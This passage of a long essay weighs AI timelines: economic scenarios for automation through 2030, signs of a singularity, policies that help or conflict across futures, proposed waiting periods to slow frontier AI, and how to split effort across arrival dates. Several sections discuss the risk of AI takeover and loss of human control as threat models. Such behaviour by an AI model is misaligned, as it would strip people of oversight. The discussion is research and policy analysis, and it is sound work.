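| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The average wage rises in all three scenarios, even though Korinek and Suh found that wages could collapse. By 2030, even in the extreme scenario, AI does only about 30% of the work that people used to do, and people remain essential for the rest. Builders and electricians gain most because demand for their work grows as the economy gets richer, and AI does none of it. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth from its mid-2026 level.

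Owners of capital do far better than workers as a group. In the extreme scenario, their income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI. Total labour income barely changes, because 45% of a much larger economy is about the same amount as 60% of the economy without AI. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI, but Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers of that size in response to technological change have no precedent.

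The wage results depend strongly on how easily the economy can add capital when its return rises. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% below the path without AI. If the supply is unlimited at the usual return, the average wage ends up 30.1% above that path. So-so automation is especially bad when capital is scarce. When Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capabilities with the extreme scenario's disruption and a weak supply of capital, GDP still rises by 7.2%, but fully compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the gain.

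The outcome also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages could fall freely, they would be 42% below the path without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages were very rigid, they would be 2.8% above that path, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Displaced workers would be hit hard in both cases, but the unemployment figures would show a crisis only in the second.

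Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and fed their answers into the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks well suited to it.

### What the scenarios leave out

Robotics is the largest omission for anyone in a manual trade. Korinek and colleagues model AI's effect on cognitive tasks only, which is largely why they stop at 2030. The 34% rise in other workers' pay depends on machines not also taking over the jobs that displaced office workers move into. Korinek told Sablik that people may be underestimating robotics, because robots become much more useful once capable AI controls them.

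The study also leaves out business cycles, financial crises, politics and catastrophic risks. In a real recession, laid-off workers cut their spending, which causes further layoffs, but this doesn't happen in the study's model. The model also assumes that everyone within a group earns the same wage, and that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10–20% of their earnings, and those who change occupation lose the most.

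A singularity cannot happen in this model. Better AI raises GDP, which increases the research budget, but the research does not improve AI. Physical tasks also slow growth. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues include any gains from AI improving itself in their assumptions about AI's productivity, and they call their estimate of the effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

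Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, commented on an early draft. Anthropic incorporated some of their criticisms and listed others as still open. Some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink rather than grow. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Reviewers also noted that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a crude picture of what losing a job costs them.

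The extreme scenario is not an upper limit. It assumes that AI can affect half of all human work by 2030, or about 80% of cognitive work. Lifland and colleagues think that, without a slowdown, AI may outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If it does, the 80% figure is too low, and slow adoption would be the main limit on the effects.

### The evidence so far

AI still does too little of the economy's work to have changed national economic figures much. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) estimated the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, counting a task at half weight when Claude only helped. The average was 22% in cognitive occupations, 1% in others and 14% overall. But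 people don't use AI every time they do these tasks. Korinek and colleagues assume they used it one time in ten as of mid-2026, which implies that AI was used in about 1.4% of human work.

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment comes from people starting their careers. Anthropic's economic policy framework, published in June 2026, summarizes two studies, one by Massenkoff and McCrory and the other *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), as finding that entry-level employment has grown more weakly in recent years in the US occupations most exposed to AI. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but firms in exposed industries can also cut hiring for unrelated reasons.

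If AI is responsible, the effect should appear first among new entrants. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, about 0.63% of cognitive workers quit each month, or a little over 7% a year. A firm that stopped replacing them could shrink by that much without layoffs. Existing staff would notice little, but graduates would find fewer openings. The substantial scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 3.9% in three and a half years, could look like this for most of the period.

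Korinek and colleagues judge that effects on the wider labour market have been muted even as use of AI has grown rapidly, and they describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. They treat US unemployment of 3.8% in 2025 and a conventional labour share of 60% as the normal state of the economy. Muted effects are consistent with Acemoglu's estimate. They are also consistent with the early stage of the extreme scenario, because all three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and nearly all the divergence between them comes after 2027. The muted effects so far are therefore little evidence against large effects later.

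### Telling a temporary shock from a lasting one

Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles down, from an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human work stays much lower. The two need different responses, since a displaced worker can wait out a temporary shock on savings or benefits, but they could look the same for years. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse early both in the scenario with a bout of automation and in the one where AGI arrives within five years. Wages recover only in the first scenario, and not until around year 9.

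In the meantime, the two scenarios differ in how much work is left that machines can't do. In the bout of automation, machines quickly take over a large batch of tasks, then automation slows, which gives capital time to catch up and make labour scarce again. On the way to AGI, automation continues until no tasks are left. So what happens to people after they lose their jobs matters more than how many lose them. If occupations that AI hasn't reached are hiring, pay in them is rising and newcomers keep their jobs, the shock is probably temporary. If automation soon reaches those occupations too, and pay there also falls behind output, the loss of demand for labour is more likely to last.

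The unemployment rate is a poor guide by itself. It can stay low through a lasting fall in demand for labour if workers accept large pay cuts, such as the 42% cut in the flexible-wage version of the extreme scenario. It also excludes people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic recommends also watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. The labour share can mislead by itself too. In the substantial scenario, it falls by almost four points while the average wage rises. A falling labour share is much more worrying when wages are also falling in most occupations.

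In a 2026 slide presentation, Korinek listed the symptoms he would expect of a take-off, the start of a singularity: rapid scientific progress in fields other than AI, a fall in the relative value of cognitive labour, self-replicating robots that devalue physical labour, and rapid economic growth. Two of these can occur without a singularity, since ordinary automation also makes cognitive labour cheaper and the extreme scenario includes growth of 15% a year without one. A better test is whether progress keeps accelerating because AI is improving AI, and whether the acceleration spreads to other sciences and to physical production.

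Some of this has begun. AI has produced results in mathematics, and METR has estimated an acceleration at Anthropic. But mathematics needs no laboratories, factories or clinical trials, so similar speed in chemistry or medicine would be stronger evidence. Korinek expected the most direct warning to come from tests of AI's abilities, and expected productivity and labour-market statistics to change last. A singularity could therefore be under way in a few AI companies while unemployment is still close to 4%.

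## Which preparations serve both futures and which conflict

Spare cash, good data and sturdy infrastructure are useful both for near-term automation and for a singularity. A long degree may be worth little if a singularity comes first, but it doesn't make the singularity more dangerous. The difficult cases are measures that help in one future and do harm in the other, such as letting anyone download the most powerful AI models.

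In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sorted policies in roughly this way. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, but looked for policies that people who expect superintelligence could also support. They call these "no regret" policies and separate them from measures that would help if AI is an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The table extends their sorting to households and to measures aimed mainly at a singularity.

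| Preparation | If automation continues gradually | If a singularity comes soon |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI's effects | Helps | Helps |
| General resilience | Helps | Helps, unless people lose control of AI altogether |
| Liquid savings | Helps | Probably helps |
| A long degree, or founding a research field | Helps | Little use |
| Research on controlling superintelligent AI | Some use | Helps |
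| Releasing powerful models openly | Helps | Could do serious harm |
| Limiting who can build powerful AI | Could do harm | Helps, if governments can enforce it |
| Controls on chip exports | May backfire by the mid-2030s | Helps |

### What helps in both futures

Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Such monitoring is useful in both futures, which can look alike at first. Labour statistics would show whether displaced workers were finding other jobs. Governments would also need data from inside AI companies to learn whether AI was taking over AI research.

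The case for resilience is that safety devices can't prevent every accident. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". When a system has many interacting parts and little slack between them, some failures will spread before anyone understands them, however good the safety devices are. Firms are now adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

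Jackson concludes that countries should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that limits this harm could overtake one that got advanced AI first. Suppose two countries each gain 100 units of benefit a year from it. One starts two years earlier but loses 30 units a year to accidents, while the other loses only 15. The slower country's total moves ahead a little over 11 years after the faster one started. These numbers are invented, but they show that such an advantage builds slowly, and a singularity might not allow that much time.

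Resilience also becomes more valuable as accidents get worse and spread more easily, so Jackson regards it as a hedge. But his four scenarios all lie between abundance and extinction. Backup power and spare hospital beds would get a country through a blackout caused by AI, although they would do little against an AI that had escaped human control.

Liquid savings, meaning cash or assets that a household can sell within days, are useful because they don't commit the household to any one plan. They can cover rent after an ordinary layoff, or pay for a move or other change of plan if events speed up. They are less dependable in a singularity, which could change prices unpredictably.

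### What helps in one future only

Many of the most valuable preparations take years to pay off. Ord's essay for Forethought lists several, including completing a PhD, rising through a government department and building a movement. He gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity. It has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years, and nobody looking only three years ahead would have started it. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

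Work on controlling superintelligent AI would probably produce something useful even if a singularity never came. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so they see no point in trying to guarantee that such a system would share human values. Yet they credit safety researchers with many ideas that help with ordinary systems, such as using one AI to check the actions that another proposes, and designing agents that pass risky decisions to a person.

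### What helps in one future and hurts in the other

If AI is an ordinary technology, open release of AI models spreads power among many developers and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. It also keeps everyone from depending on one product, the kind of dependence that let computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If superintelligence is possible, open release increases the number of developers who could build or modify a powerful system and lose control of it.

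Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models for now, while getting better at changing course if AI develops differently than they expect. This is sensible advice for most of the measures in this group, because a government can reverse a competition rule or merge two regulators within a year or so. But readiness to change course offers much less protection with open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

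Restricting who can build powerful AI has the reverse effect. With only a handful of developers, governments could watch them all, which would matter greatly if one mistake could be catastrophic. But the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect enforcement to become steadily more draconian. They also argue that restrictions would make society dependent on a few companies and give only those companies' researchers the access needed for good safety research.

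The same measure can help or hurt depending only on the date. US export controls on chips slow China down if the critical years come soon. But Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, with the controls as the incentive. The White House considered this when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. Some job-support schemes could also backfire if the jobs they support are never coming back.

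### Whether automation is the early stage of a singularity

Sorting preparations this way treats the two futures as alternatives, but many people who work on AI safety think that near-term automation leads to a singularity. Williams (2026) sets out their reasoning in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: AI automates most AI research, the faster progress soon produces superintelligence, and superintelligence soon transforms the world. On this view, automating programming at an AI company is the first step towards a singularity. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned of a "real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them.

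Some people have recently adopted this view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls spending a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn as people do was holding back its productivity. He still thinks so, but now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The best reply is that every link in the chain could fail. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, that automating a process need not speed up progress, and that faster progress need not lead to still faster progress. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Similarly, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If everyone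 consults similar AI models, their ideas may also become more alike. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task. People would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks, and that work would limit the overall pace.

METR's November estimate attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which counts against part of this reply. Automating research seems to have sped up progress, at least at one company. But the estimate doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself, or that hospitals and factories will change any sooner.

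Narayanan and Kapoor's own view depends mostly on what happens in hospitals and factories. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps, each with its own speed limit. Electric generators brought little visible productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty.

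*AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is strongest when applied to AI companies. A company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. Most of its experiments run on computers, and a failed one does little harm, so its situation is closer to AlphaZero's than to a self-driving car's. If control can be lost inside such a company, slow adoption elsewhere won't protect people. Narayanan and Kapoor's critics have most reason to doubt the pair's assumption that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it.

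In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. But the two sides share some common ground on policy. Narayanan's September note describes "full RSI", recursive self-improvement in a closed loop with no people involved, as the point where human control could break down. He considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. Anthropic's chief executive also wants a legal limit on it. Data on how much AI research still involves people would therefore be useful to both sides, though they expect different results.

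### Whether concern about a singularity crowds out present harms

Even preparations that don't conflict might compete for attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public debates risk, disputes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Critics who share the editorial's concern think speculation about extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

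*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, recruited through the online panel Prolific between February and June 2024. Each sample was balanced by ideology and gender. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

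The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main evidence that they distract from those harms came in May, when they lowered the harms' rated impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the effect did not appear in the larger June study. Even after reading the existential headlines, respondents still rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones.

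This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation. A respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a parliament that spends a week on one bill can't spend it on another. Legislators and grant-makers also hear the same arguments for years rather than minutes. The early policy record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed a surge of concern about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. At the UK's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers.

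Campaigns for either kind of preparation may win more public support if they start with jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that messages about nearer harms such as unemployment raise concern. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation and another for a campaign agency, so they studied persuasion rather than the size of the risks.

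### What a missed date costs

Publicizing an early date can help people prepare if AI comes early, but hurt later preparation if it comes late. By Kokotajlo's March figures, anyone who had announced 2028, his most likely year, would have had a 73% chance of looking wrong. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may intend it as a median.

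If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, Ord thinks unemployment could be in double digits and public feeling about AI very strong, so governments might consider measures that are politically impossible today. But the people who had spent years developing such measures might have lost their influence by then, because the changes they warned of had not come after so long.

Ord advises people to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI comes late. He would also tailor fewer plans to the people who currently run companies and governments, since most of them will eventually be replaced. He suggests that a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's forecast would say that AI could come anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance of falling outside that range. This is less memorable than "2027", but it still gives a minister a reason to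 act this year, and an uneventful 2027 wouldn't refute it.

### Slowing AI development

Slower development would allow more time for nearly every other preparation. Workers would have longer to change jobs, the economy to build the capital that keeps labour scarce, and researchers to learn how to control more capable systems. Some automation would continue even during a complete pause, because firms could still put existing models to new uses.

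Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have. The government could block dangerous training or releases. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could lengthen the wait substantially.

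Anthropic has taken two smaller steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely ahead of one another by more than a few months.

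Forecasters expect these measures to have modest effects. Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Median delay according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
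|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the company's researchers continue their other work during the wait, using the previous AI model, which is only a little worse. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimates slightly understates the delay's effect. Both sets of estimates come from that same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

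Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would wait longer for benefits such as new medicines.

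Others doubt that Anthropic is giving up much. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had previously described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been fairer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

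David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and firms with many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't, as Anthropic's delay shows, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which is why Amodei wants a law. Sacks's point about small firms is a good reason to limit the rules to the most capable models. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws.

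A waiting period is a better hedge than most ways of slowing AI, because it does little harm if Narayanan is right. If automated research doesn't produce runaway progress, each company goes two or three months without a somewhat better research tool, and its customers can still use the new model in the meantime. If it does, the same rule gives people several more months, enough to improve security or finish a round of safety tests. The delay would hardly change the 20-year-old's decision about her degree, because four more months of her graduate premium are worth about 7,000 dollars.

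## Dividing effort when the probabilities are usable

Forecasters disagree too much for anyone to put an exact probability on each date, but rough probabilities are enough to divide effort sensibly. A planner first sorts the possible arrival dates into a few ranges and gives each range a weight:

$$w = p \times m \times s$$

Here $p$ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within the range, $m$ is the leverage of work aimed at that range, and $s$ is the share of dates in the range that leave enough time to finish the work. If some dates are more likely than others, they should count more heavily in $s$.

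### A worked split

Suppose a community of researchers and funders puts a 20% probability on arrival within five years and 80% on later dates. Few people would be ready for early arrival, so suppose each unit of work aimed at it does three times as much good as a unit aimed at late arrival. If all the work finishes in time, early arrival has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and late arrival 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

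The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish, meaning how much less the hundredth researcher adds than the first. Let $x$ be the share of effort that goes to early arrival. If returns are constant, the total value is $0.6x + 0.8(1-x)$, which is highest when $x$ is zero. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same amount, the total is $0.6\ln x + 0.8\ln(1-x)$, and the best $x$ is 0.6/1.4, or 43%. Square-root returns fall between the two, with the best shares proportional to the squares of the weights, which gives 36% for early arrival and 64% for late.

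| Returns to effort | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 100% |
| Square root | 36% | 64% |
| Logarithmic | 43% | 57% |

With constant returns, a small change in probability can reverse the answer. If the chance of early arrival were 26% instead of 20%, the weights would be 0.78 for early arrival and 0.74 for late, and all the effort would move from late to early. With logarithmic returns, the early share would rise only from 43% to 51%. Most fields do their easiest and most useful work first, so a community's returns diminish and it should nearly always spread its effort. The split doesn't have to be exact. With square-root returns, an even split achieves 99% of the best possible value, compared with 80% for putting everything into late arrival and 60% for putting everything into early arrival.

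Lead time can change these weights a lot. If a project takes two years and arrival is equally likely in each of the first five, the project finishes in time only if arrival comes in the last three. The early weight then falls from 0.6 to 0.36, and the early share under logarithmic returns falls to 31%.

The November forecasts raise the probability of early arrival but also leave less time to prepare for it. Combining them with Ord's, as earlier, gives a probability of about 39% for arrival before 2028 and 61% for later. Applying the leverage of 3 to the early case again gives weights of 1.17 and 0.61. But 2028 is about 13 months away, and a six-month project would finish in time for just over half of the possible arrival dates before then. That reduces the early weight to 0.63, almost the same as the late one.

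### Why one person can specialise

One person does too little of a field's work to change its returns much. Her returns are therefore close to constant, and she does best by putting all her effort into one range of dates. Her skills often strengthen the case for concentrating, since two half-built organisations are usually worth less than one that works.

Which range she should choose depends on how many people already work on each. Suppose 100 people work in the field in the example, 60 on early arrival and 40 on late, with logarithmic returns. One more person adds about 0.6/60 = 0.01 on early arrival and 0.8/40 = 0.02 on late arrival, so she would do twice as much good working on late arrival. As people move from early to late, the difference shrinks, and it disappears when about 43 work on early arrival and 57 on late. At that point she should choose by personal fit. Someone who is 30%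 better at early work should do it, even if she thinks late arrival is more likely.

Ord recommended much the same in his interview with Wiblin. He wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible timeframe, but he doesn't think each person has to hedge across all of them. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

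In his essay for Forethought, Ord also wants the joint portfolio to lean further towards early arrival than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. The worked split does this by giving 36–43% of the effort to a future with a 20% chance. Ord thinks governments do much too little of this kind of hedging. He suspects that AI safety specialists may have gone past hedging to betting on early arrival, but he isn't sure, because the whole portfolio is hard to see. This makes the rule harder to apply, since the newcomer in the example can choose well only if she knows about the 60 and the 40.

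### Estimating leverage for 2027, 2035 and 2045

The leverage of 3 in the example is invented. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill tried to estimate real values in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), a rough research note. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research (the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045), leaving aside how likely each date is.

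They separate two ways of doing good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Let $S$ be the probability of avoiding a takeover and $V$ the value of the future without one, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The expected value is $S \times V$, and work that changes both adds

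$$\Delta S \times V + S' \times \Delta V$$

where $S'$ is the probability of avoiding a takeover after the work. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more when the future would otherwise go well, and improving the future is worth more when people are likely to keep control of it.

To estimate $V$, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, which requires four steps to go well. They each guessed the probability of each step going well, given that the earlier ones had. In the table, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

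| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all resources | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They think their values through well and strike good bargains with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
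| All four | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

The last row is the product of the figures above it. For 2045, Forethought gives 0.14 and 0.043, but the first looks like an arithmetic error. By both authors' estimates, a future in which AI research is automated by 2035 is worth more than one with either of the other dates. It is worth about 30% more than the 2027 future according to Taylor and about 50% more according to MacAskill.

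Taylor's first row shows why the middle date does best. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives the US an 85% chance of becoming powerful enough to dominate every other country and, if it does, a 22% chance of a coup there. She gives China a 10% chance of the same advantage and, if it gains it, a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2045, she puts the risk of a US coup at only 7%, because slower progress gives institutions more warning, but China's chance of dominance at 50%.

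These numbers are fragile, as Taylor and MacAskill say, so the formula is more useful than the 30–50%. Before doing the exercise, they thought later dates would probably lead to better futures. Afterwards, they thought a slightly different model, or the same guesses made on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. Their ratios are similar even though they differ by a factor of almost five on how good the 2027 future would be. That is mildly reassuring, but they had shared arguments with each other, so their estimates aren't independent.

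### Why workers and funders reach different answers

Someone might be able to cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. By this estimate, they would need to cut it by 1.3–1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this, because few other people would have had time to join them.

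An early date is a disadvantage for funders, because tens of billions of dollars can't do much good in a year or two if the organisations that would use the money don't exist yet. A later date gives funders time to start them and train researchers. With a later date, progress would probably also be slower after AI took over AI research. That could give funders an extended period to hire AI workers about as capable as people, thousands at a time and all equally skilled. So Taylor and MacAskill advise funders working against takeover to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

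Waiting also lets resources grow. Effective altruism, the movement that has supplied much of the funding for AI safety, has historically grown by about 10–25% a year in both people and money. At those rates, both would grow two- to sixfold in the eight years from 2027 to 2035. The copy of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* on the movement's forum cautions that committed money grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, but by only 24% excluding money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed.

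For people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour even later dates, such as 2045, because people are then more likely to have avoided a takeover. They are unsure whether the work would get easier. People who work on AI safety currently have close ties to the leading companies, and they would lose much of that access if a government took over AI development or China moved ahead.

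Leverage of 3 looks high by this standard. If the 2035 future is worth 40% more than the 2027 one, a worker would have to cut takeover risk by more than four times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case to have that much leverage. With leverage of 1.5, the early weight in the worked split falls to 0.3, and early arrival gets 27% of the effort under logarithmic returns.

### Whether early work carries over

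People who favour concentrating on early dates reply that such work is rarely wasted if AI comes late. A team that learns to monitor this year's AI agents will still have its skills and tools in 2035. It can also test its ideas on real systems, which is harder for a team preparing for AI that nobody has designed yet. A plan to build a new field over ten years would help little if AI arrives next year.

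This carry-over can reverse the split in the worked example. Let $t$ be the fraction of early-focused effort that also counts as effort for late arrival. With constant returns, a unit of early work is worth $0.6 + 0.8t$, which is more than the 0.8 from late work when $t$ is above 25%. With logarithmic returns, the early share becomes 43% divided by $(1-t)$, so a carry-over of 25% raises it to 57% and one of 50% raises it to 86%.

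How much carries over depends on the work. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that influence over AI developers would fade with a half-life of about 2.8 years, because other companies overtake the ones a funder has influence with. They guessed that research would lose only about 3% of its value a year. After ten years, 74% of the research's value would remain, well above the 25% mark, but only 8% of the influence gained by lobbying. Research on one particular kind of AI may lose value faster. They guessed that only 1–30% of the work on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050.

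Forethought accepts that research that prepares for AI arriving early builds a community that could later work on other problems, but warns that some preparations for a late arrival have to start now. Preparing for an early arrival can also do harm if it leads a company to race to build AI first so that it is built safely.

The newest argument for concentrating on the short term is mostly about influence. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety should switch to work that could bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. They could press the AI companies directly or lobby California's government, and they could also lobby the federal government if an incident about ten times as severe as OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging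 Face happens soon.

The weighting rule can't be used to fully evaluate this plan, because it takes the arrival date as given and a successful pause would change that date. The case for adding a few dozen lobbyists is strong, because the potential benefit is large and few people are doing this work. There is a weaker case for moving most of the field into lobbying, because legislators can meet only so many people and Jurkovic puts about half the probability on arrival after early 2028, when influence won this winter will already have begun to fade.

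### Ord's case for slow projects

Ord worries that his colleagues have become too quick to dismiss anything that takes more than a few years. He nearly made this mistake with *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI might arrive before the book could have any effect. It came out in time, and people working on these risks still tell him it inspired them to start. He estimates that another book would keep about 80% of its value despite its five-year lead time.

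A project that keeps 80% of its value beats a quick alternative if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as good, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. More generally, the slow project has to be better by a factor of

$$M > \frac{1}{1 - F(L)}$$

where $F(L)$ is the probability of arrival before the work pays off. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033. By that forecast, a project due to pay off then would keep 37% of its value and would have to be 2.7 times as good. Ord told Wiblin that losing even 50% is easy to outweigh if a project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

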